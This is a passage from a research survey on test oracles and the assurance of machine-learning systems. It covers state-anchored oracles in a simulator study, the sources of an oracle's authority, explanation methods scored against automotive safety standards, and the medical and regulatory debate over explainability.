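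*GAssert* (Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2021) automates the repairs. It repeatedly combines and alters candidate assertions, then returns the one that misses the fewest faults among those that raise no false alarms. For a method that rounds x down, one initial assertion required x to be greater than the result. It raised a false alarm for 5.0, which rounds to 5, and failed to catch a mutant that rounded 0.33 to −1. An improved version fixes both mistakes by requiring x to be at least the result and less than the result plus 1.

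On 34 Java methods, GAssert's assertions missed 40% fewer faults than the initial assertions. Terragni and colleagues validated GAssert's assertions with tests and mutants from different tools, so they could not do well just by fitting the examples used to improve them. Their mutation score was 34% higher on average than that of the initial assertions, and they raised no false alarms.

But without a person to consult, GAssert takes its examples of correct behaviour from the program under test. If a bug already affects those runs, GAssert treats the wrong results as correct and rejects assertions that would catch them. "No false alarms" therefore means only that the assertions held for the current program in every validation test.

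EvoSuite, a widely used test generator, has the same limitation. *TOGLL* (2024) explains that EvoSuite runs a program and writes the values it observes into the tests as the expected ones. Such tests can reveal that a later version behaves differently, but not that the current version is wrong. *TOGLL* instead uses language models to write the oracles. About 25% of its assertions failed on correct programs, compared with 47% for an earlier learned method.

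### When the expected value moves with the fault

Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measures the disadvantage of taking expected values from the system under test. Canedo calls the source of the expected value the oracle's anchoring. An oracle is specification-anchored if the value comes from outside the code under test, for example from a published procedure, and state-anchored if it comes from that code, directly or indirectly.

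The study concerns an air traffic control simulator. Waiting aircraft fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern over a fixed point. The pattern's width is twice the aircraft's turn radius, which grows with the square of its speed in the case studied. A test required the simulated width to be within 6% of the expected width, but it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function and the simulated aircraft's actual speed.

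Suppose a fault makes aircraft fly at 200 knots instead of 230. The pattern then shrinks to (200/230)², or about 0.76, of its original size. The table gives invented widths in nautical miles.

| | Simulated width | Expected width | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Fault, expected width from the simulator | 3.02 | 3.02 | 1.00 | Pass |
| Fault, expected width from the published speed | 3.02 | 4.00 | 0.76 | Fail |

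If a fault multiplies both the measured value m and the expected value e by k, then km/ke = m/e, so comparing their ratio gives the same result as it would without the fault. More test inputs can't help, because the problem is in the oracle.

Canedo tested this explanation by anchoring one test to an outside value and removing the anchor from another. When the holding test took its expected speed from the published procedure, with no new assertion, it caught 21 of 46 mutants, up from 13. The other test was a healthy one for a module that holds a flickering signal steady for up to four seconds. It had kept its own count of how long the signal had been missing. When Canedo made it read the module's own timer instead, it caught 14 of 19 mutants, down from 18. A pseudo-oracle that took its expected values from an independent second implementation caught the same 18 as the original test.

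Whether an oracle is state-anchored depends on which code is under test. In another experiment, a terrain-warning test took its expected value from the aircraft's vertical speed. Replacing that expected value with an independent one made no difference when all the mutants were in the warning code. When Canedo also mutated the code that calculates vertical speed, the test with the independent value caught three more mutants.

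State-anchoring only sometimes makes a test miss faults. Canedo found six instances in 12 test suites, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants recovered. In these two, the anchored value determined the reference value that the test compared with the measurement, and the fault shifted both together. Other instances used the anchored value only to place an aircraft at the start of a scenario or to calculate a very loose limit.

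These numbers come from one author's study of one system, and the same person wrote the simulator and its tests with the help of a language model. The eight recovered mutants are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same three tests killed all of them. Canedo describes them as one symptom counted eight ways. The algebra doesn't depend on who wrote the code, but the study doesn't show how much state-anchoring weakens tests in other systems.

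The study also led to the discovery of a real fault. When two aircraft come too close, the simulator should tell one to climb and the other to descend. In some situations, a later step changed the instructions so that both aircraft climbed. The log recorded the instructions as they were before that step, so they were opposite in all 147 recorded alerts. A language model's written reasoning can mislead a tester in a similar way if it describes plausible steps to an answer that something else determined.

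The coverage measures that Hossain and Dwyer describe can't reveal state-anchoring. They check whether the code influences a value that the oracle examines. In the holding test, the code influences both the measured and the expected value, and Canedo points out that such an oracle would get a perfect score.

### TOKI's keywords come partly from the classifier

TOKI, the oracle for text classifiers, is partly state-anchored by Canedo's definition. Its attribution scores have to come from the classifier, because an oracle cannot judge a classifier's reasons without observing it. The problem is that the standard for judging those scores also comes partly from the classifier. Tung and colleagues sort a pool of words into keywords and non-keywords, and the pool consists of words the classifier relied on. If the classifier had learned something else, the pool would be different, and the verdict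 might be too.

Suppose a film-review classifier treats the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review, because most horror films in its training data had bad reviews. Suppose also that the embeddings place "horror" closest to other genre words, such as "slasher", and a little further from "dreadful".

- If the classifier also relies on "slasher" and "thriller", the three words form a cluster. Its average is far from the class name "negative", so "horror" becomes a non-keyword and counts against the prediction.
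- If "horror" is the only genre word the classifier relies on, it may join a cluster with "dreadful" and "terrible". The average of this cluster is close to "negative", so "horror" becomes a keyword and counts in the prediction's favour.

The classifier uses "horror" for the same bad reason in both cases, but the verdict can change because of other words it has learned.

Unlike in the holding test, the fault doesn't cancel out completely, because other parts of TOKI's standard, the class name and the dictionary synonyms that set the threshold, don't depend on the classifier. They can keep a word such as "through" out of the keywords even if the classifier relies on it. The embeddings are a less certain safeguard because one of the embedding methods and several of the classifiers in the benchmark are based on BERT, so the oracle and the classifier may share some associations.

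Researchers could measure the disadvantage as Canedo did. They could plant known shortcuts in several classifiers and run TOKI twice on each, once with the usual word lists and once with lists from an independent source. An independent standard can also cause more false alarms, as it did in the version of TOKI that compared words only with the class name.

### What one would point to in defending a verdict

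A standard from outside the model may still be a poor one. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) define an oracle's source of authority as what someone would point to when defending a pass or a fail. Two tests may contain the same line of code, requiring a program to report that 1900 was not a leap year, even though one is based on the program's documentation and the other on a language model's memory. If the program fails, only the first tester can defend the result with a document that other people can inspect.

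Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write test oracles or act as them. The main source of authority was a description of the intended behaviour in 35 studies, and the existing code or its tests in 17. In another 17, it was only what the language model had learned in training. The rest relied mainly on people's criteria, a second implementation or an earlier version.

The phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how an oracle reaches a verdict, not the source of its authority. The language model may be applying a written requirement, a person's criteria or its own general knowledge. In the study of collapsed-lung classifiers, a language model used its general knowledge to decide which features were spurious. A developer could better defend that judgement by citing a clinical guideline.

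A second implementation also has more authority if it is more independent. Mughal and Bilal rank a separately developed program above a comparison of existing programs, and both above a vote among programs that one language model wrote. This ranking agrees with the evidence that models often make the same mistakes.

The ranking rests on conceptual arguments, not measured error rates, and Mughal and Bilal concede that a faulty specification can be worse than a well-tested second program. Few of the 83 studies they reviewed could settle such questions. Researchers compared the new oracle with a reference oracle in 52 studies, but they used mutation analysis in only 13 to check whether it caught faults. Resemblance to a reference oracle is weak evidence that an oracle is correct, since the faulty assertion for the larger of two numbers lacked only one condition. The review also provides little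 evidence about learned models, because only two of the studies tested machine-learning systems.

### The references compared

The table applies these questions to the references researchers have tried for learned models. The norm is the standard the oracle uses to decide what the model should have done.

| Reference | What it observes | Source of the norm | Is the norm independent of the model? | Error rates |
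|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, as in TOKI | Scores for words in the input | Class name, embeddings and the classifier's own words | Partly | Measured against human judgements of plausibility, not against known shortcuts |
| Surrogate model that a person reads | A readable copy of the model | The reader's knowledge | Yes, although the copy is not | Unknown |
| Transparent model trained on outcomes | Outputs | Past records | Partly, as both models often learn from the same records | Measurable if the records are right for the purpose |
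| Causal graph of the world | How outputs respond to changed inputs | Experts' knowledge | Yes, unless the graph comes from the model's own runs | Measured for faults in random programs, hardly at all for learned models |
| Known algorithm | Effects of swapping internal states | Mathematics or logic | Yes, but researchers fit the alignment map to the network | Measured on small networks with known circuits |
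| Explanations in words | Written reasoning or activations | The person or model that judges the explanation | Depends on the judge | Measured for planted hints, secrets and behaviours, with few sound models |

The references that reveal most about a model's reasons tend to provide no independent standard of correctness. A causal graph does provide one, but it is compared only with the model's outputs, so it depends on good tests. A known algorithm provides a standard for the model's internal steps, but only for a few tasks.

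A tester can combine an observation from inside the model with a norm from outside it. For example, an activation reader might indicate that a classifier uses a chest drain, which a causal graph drawn by doctors excludes as evidence. But either part can be wrong. If the reader is right in 80% of cases and the graph in 90%, and their errors are independent, both are right in only 72%. Researchers have to test the two parts together on planted faults to learn the error rate of the whole oracle.

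### A general threshold or a standard for each purpose

The criteria of Staats and colleagues include the specification, so the same oracle can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. For instance, an oracle that rejects the asthma pattern suits the hospital but not the insurer. A buyer choosing between two oracles therefore can't rely on a single threshold, such as a mutation score of 90%.

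The purpose also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. When faults are rare, most alarms can turn out to be false, as TOKI's did on the software issues. A developer looking for examples to inspect could still use such an oracle, but a clinic that withheld every flagged diagnosis would mostly withhold correct ones. Terragni and colleagues designed GAssert to avoid false alarms first, because debugging each one takes a lot of effort. An auditor looking for sabotage might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real case.

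Mutation scores are also hard to compare across studies. Canedo's original holding tests scored 26% when mutants in code the tests never ran were counted, and 41% when they were excluded. The same tests would fail or pass a 40% threshold depending on the counting rule. The choice of faults matters at least as much. An oracle for image classifiers could score very well on shortcuts as obvious as a red dot in a fixed corner and miss every subtler one. Canedo also cites a large study that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults after controlling for test-suite size.

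These are good reasons to reject one number for all oracles. But if each developer sets a separate standard, they can choose the purpose, the faults and the acceptable error rate after seeing the results. Even an honest developer may choose badly. Canedo had checked each of the simulator's oracles against a hand-picked fault, and the holding test had passed. The same person had written the oracle and chosen the fault, so the check had the same blind spot as the oracle.

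A threshold is therefore most useful when it applies to a stated purpose and a fixed set of faults. A hospital could require an oracle for X-ray classifiers to catch nine in ten networks with a planted tag or drain shortcut, and to raise false alarms for fewer than one in twenty sound networks. Those figures would depend on how serious each kind of error is for the hospital, but any hospital should set its limits before the test and have someone other than the oracle's developers plant the faults. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in twenty, the test also needs at least 59 sound networks, even if the oracle raises no false alarms, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

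## What safety standards ask of explanations

A hospital that sets limits for an oracle must still decide whether the classifier itself is safe enough to use. In industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, developers support such decisions with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular environment. When the argument concerns safety, engineers call it a safety case.

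A safety argument begins with one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a component that reads road signs for a self-driving car. The component could miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, or misjudge a sign's position, so that the car stops on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. A developer might make a separate claim about each failure and support it with test results. The argument also states its assumptions, such as the type of camera, and holds only where those assumptions are true.

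*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building such a case. Developers must always state requirements for performance and robustness. A performance requirement might be to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a robustness requirement might be to detect them whatever their pose. The acceptable level of risk comes from outside the model, for example from an existing system's record, a standard or expert judgement.

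Test results also depend on how the data were labelled. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model's errors fell by 30% after researchers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

AMLAS has no general requirement for explanations, so a developer can follow it and complete a safety case without explaining any predictions. Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint", which developers should list as a safety requirement only if they can link it clearly to a safety outcome. A radiologist who is supposed to catch a classifier's mistakes might need explanations of its predictions, while an automatic braking system has no such user.

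Explanations have a larger place in ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the specification's annexes treats explainability as a safety-related property. The main text describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in an AI component, and how the resulting error spreads through the system. Developers have to identify these faults, weaknesses and errors in their safety analysis.

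### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues argue that engineers choose explanation methods by popularity instead of by the evidence they need. They report that SHAP is the most common method in a survey of 84 papers on explaining self-driving systems. The analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 concerns a chain of causes and effects, but SHAP returns a ranked list of features, which does not show causal links even when it is accurate.

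To find out where this matters, they derived 19 criteria from AMLAS and three road-vehicle standards, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. The criteria cover seven stages of a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating accidents.

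The researchers then scored six kinds of explanation:

- SHAP scores.
- Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps of the image regions that mattered.
- Counterfactual explanations, which show a change to the input that would have changed the output.
- Structural causal models.
- Causal tracing, which follows causes through a system step by step.
- Chain-of-causation traces, in which a driving model states its action, the object concerned and a reason.

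A method gets 2 points if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it contains only part of it, and 0 if it cannot contain it. The score does not depend on whether the output is correct.

Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain from an input condition to a dangerous behaviour, the size of the effect, control of confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. A structural causal model gets 2 points for each, or 8 of 8. Counterfactual explanations do best among the non-causal methods, with 3 of 8. They get 1 point for the directed chain, because each one shows a single path, and 2 points in total for the other criteria. The gap is

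(best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score = (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs a causal method if the gap is at least 30%. Three stages meet this condition.

| Stage | Structural causal model | Best non-causal method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Incident investigation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
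| Data management | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Runtime monitoring | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0% |

At the remaining stages, non-causal methods did at least as well as causal ones. The chain-of-causation traces scored highest for model development. Across all 19 criteria, the structural causal model was the only method that never scored 0, while Grad-CAM scored 0 on 14.

### How much depends on the scorers

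Changing any single score by one point would not change any of the three verdicts. In the worst case, two such changes would reduce causal methods' lead to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management, both below the threshold.

The result depends more on how the criteria are worded than on the arithmetic. Priyadershi and colleagues state that five criteria are their own formalisations of what the clauses imply. All five are among the 11 criteria for the three stages where causal methods won. The criterion on confounding, for example, generalises from an advantage that ISO/PAS 8800 lists for Bayesian networks, which are graph-based models, so graph-based methods would be expected to satisfy it. The researchers also read "causal" in Pearl's sense of what would happen under an intervention, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less.

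A safety case can also establish its causal chain without an explanation method. Under AMLAS, safety engineers work out how a wrong output could lead to a hazard before anyone trains the model. They might reason that a missed stop sign leads to a car entering a junction at speed. This reasoning requires knowledge of roads and cars but no access to the network. The rubric compares explanation methods only with each other, so it can't show that developers need any of them to establish the causal chain.

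The researchers are NVIDIA employees, and they wrote the criteria and scored the methods themselves. They show little sign of having favoured the company's products, since traces from NVIDIA's driving model got full marks on only three of the 19 criteria. The bigger concern is that no outsider has yet checked their reading of the clauses. The researchers plan to have two or three external raters score the methods independently, and have promised to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

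### Whether SHAP is merely associational

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) classes SHAP as a perturbation method because it changes a model's inputs and records what happens to the output. This conflicts with part of the case against SHAP, which is that it belongs to Pearl's lowest level, association, and so cannot answer questions about interventions.

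The answer depends on the version of SHAP and on what the intervention is supposed to change. Suppose a model predicts a stopping distance of 60 m when a car's wipers are on and 40 m when they are off. It also receives a rain-sensor reading but does not use it. In the data, it rains half the time, and the wipers are on exactly when it rains.

| Score when it rains and the wipers are on | Wipers | Rain sensor |
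|---|---|---|
| Missing features filled in independently | +10 m | 0 |
| Missing features filled in with values that go with the known ones | +5 m | +5 m |

The scores in the first row correctly describe interventions on the model, because changing the wiper input alters the prediction and changing the rain input doesn't. The scores in the second row are associational, and the rain sensor gets credit only because rain and wipers go together in the data. Neither row describes an intervention on the world, where switching off the wipers would not help the car stop.

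The claim is therefore right about what causes accidents on the road, which is what an engineer identifying hazards needs to know, but too broad about how the model responds to its inputs. Correcting the scores would not change the verdict on hazard identification in any case, because no non-causal method scored above 3, and even full marks for the size of the effect would bring SHAP to at most 5 of 8. The verdict on incident investigation is less secure, because the gap could fall to 25% if SHAP got full marks for telling root causes from symptoms. SHAP would deserve those marks only when the root cause was one of the model's inputs, and not when, for example, a dirty lens had blurred the picture.

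### The pilot on driving clips

A graph would get a full score for containing a directed chain even if every arrow were in the wrong place. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and their pilot shows how much it matters. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and applied seven disturbances at various strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor. Including the undisturbed clips, this produced 79,840 cases. A driving model planned a path in each case, and the researchers measured how far the disturbance had moved the path.

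They then used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from the results. At the strictest statistical threshold, the graph connected only three of the seven disturbances to the change in path: brightness, darkness and noise. A looser threshold added fog. Rain, motion blur and the blocked sensor were never connected to it. A plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven.

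The researchers attribute the missing arrows to the statistical test. The three disturbances without arrows had smaller effects, and each applied to so few cases that at least 92% of the entries in its column were zeros. But a missing arrow means no effect, so an engineer who put this graph into a safety case would be claiming that rain does not affect the car's path, and the method would still get full marks under the rubric.

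The plain comparison measures the effect of an intervention on the input, as a metamorphic test does, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational. They applied each disturbance themselves to clips they had also run undisturbed, so nothing confounds the comparison. Inferring a graph from the pooled results complicated the analysis and lost information that the experiment had already provided.

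None of the methods was good at finding the cause of a particular failure. Attempts to identify the disturbance from its effects alone were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than always naming the most common cause would have been (30.8%). In one example, a change in brightness moved the planned path by 32 m as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the features, and the causal model pointed to a symptom instead of the cause.

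SHAP did somewhat better overall. It ranked the real disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the failures where the driving model's stated reasons had not changed. SHAP was applied to a separate model that predicts the change in path, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new clips. Some of SHAP's misses may therefore be due to that model.

The driving model's statements did not reliably indicate large changes in its path. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the path changed most, the stated action, object or reason changed in only 48.4%.

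Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a non-causal method can still be useful for screening, especially when the available causal model is weak, as long as nobody presents its results as the causal evidence in the safety case. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) require explanations for accident investigations and legal compliance to come from the process that made the decision, because an explanation built by observing the system from outside may have little to do with the actual fault. The causal model in the pilot would fail this requirement too, since the researchers fitted it to records of the system's behaviour.

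### The debate in medicine

Medical researchers disagree about whether safety cases should rely on explanations. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* argues for including them, starting from the lack of a clear specification against which to judge a learned model. It uses the example of a system that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator to show where explanations can support particular claims in a safety argument. A doctor can compare the factors the model relies on with those that ought to matter. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety.

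Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes a way to build explanations into the safety documents that Britain's National Health Service already uses. Manufacturers and hospitals keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case, but the NHS standards don't define what evidence about a model's reasoning these documents should contain. Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive", and elsewhere "core safety evidence". The two descriptions are compatible if a safety case must include explanations but can't rely on them alone.

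Gigiu illustrates the proposal with a simulated model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP shows that the model gives a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count, and little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record a hazard, add data and retrain the model, and the weights then look more balanced. They include the new SHAP scores in the safety case as evidence of validation.

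The first step is a sensible use of SHAP because it gives the developers something to investigate. The last step is weaker, since a heavy weight on age can be right if the model uses age to interpret another measurement. Balanced weights also don't show that the model misses fewer cases of sepsis. Only a test on patients' outcomes could show that. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and nobody has yet tried the framework in a working hospital.

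Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. A doctor looking at a heat map of one X-ray usually can't tell whether the model's output depended on what the doctor sees in the highlighted area. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

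Medicine has also long used treatments that nobody can fully explain. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) describes the philosopher Alex London's argument that doctors often make opaque decisions based on proven results, and that accuracy backed by evidence should matter most for AI as well.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, and that an explanation reveals causal effects only if the model is causal. But trials are slow and expensive, and developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before testing it on patients. They also argue that the objection about heat maps applies only to certain kinds of data, since a doctor can interpret a patient's glucose level but not a single pixel.

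The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. The dispute is mainly about whether to show doctors explanations as a reason to trust or reject a particular prediction.

What counts as validation also matters. In the pneumonia project, more tests on hospital records would only have confirmed the asthma rule. A trial that followed the model's advice could have exposed the fault, but only by sending patients with asthma home and recording how many died. Doctors who read the rule found the problem without putting anyone at risk. This is a good reason to inspect a model before a trial, but not to skip the trial, because doctors may miss a less familiar rule that is just as dangerous.

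Some engineers want to make explanations part of certification. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that regulators learn too little about rare failures from performance tests, and propose checking a model's explanations against physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Physics provides an independent standard precise enough for such a check, but medical knowledge is rarely that precise, so the proposal would be harder to apply to a model that predicts sepsis.

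### What regulators require

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial share of the AI medical devices the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by then used opaque models. It warns that requiring explanations would in practice mean adding them after the fact, which it advises against.

*Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), published by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, is not formal policy. It describes BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a British and American guidance document on managing the risks of machine learning in medical devices. The guidance recommends that explanations include the weight of each feature where possible. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and take other measures to reduce the risk.

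Some of the workshop's participants also warned that using one AI system as a pseudo-oracle to check another could create safety risks. One asked how anyone would know which system was right if the two disagreed, or whether both were wrong. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) acknowledges that existing rules were designed for traditional medical technology and not for the questions that AI raises.

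The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems, including medical devices. According to Gigiu, Article 13 requires transparency and information for the organisations that use a system, and the articles around it cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. A duty to inform users is much weaker than the 19 criteria for self-driving cars, because a developer could meet it by truthfully describing a dangerous rule, such as the one about asthma.

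Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).
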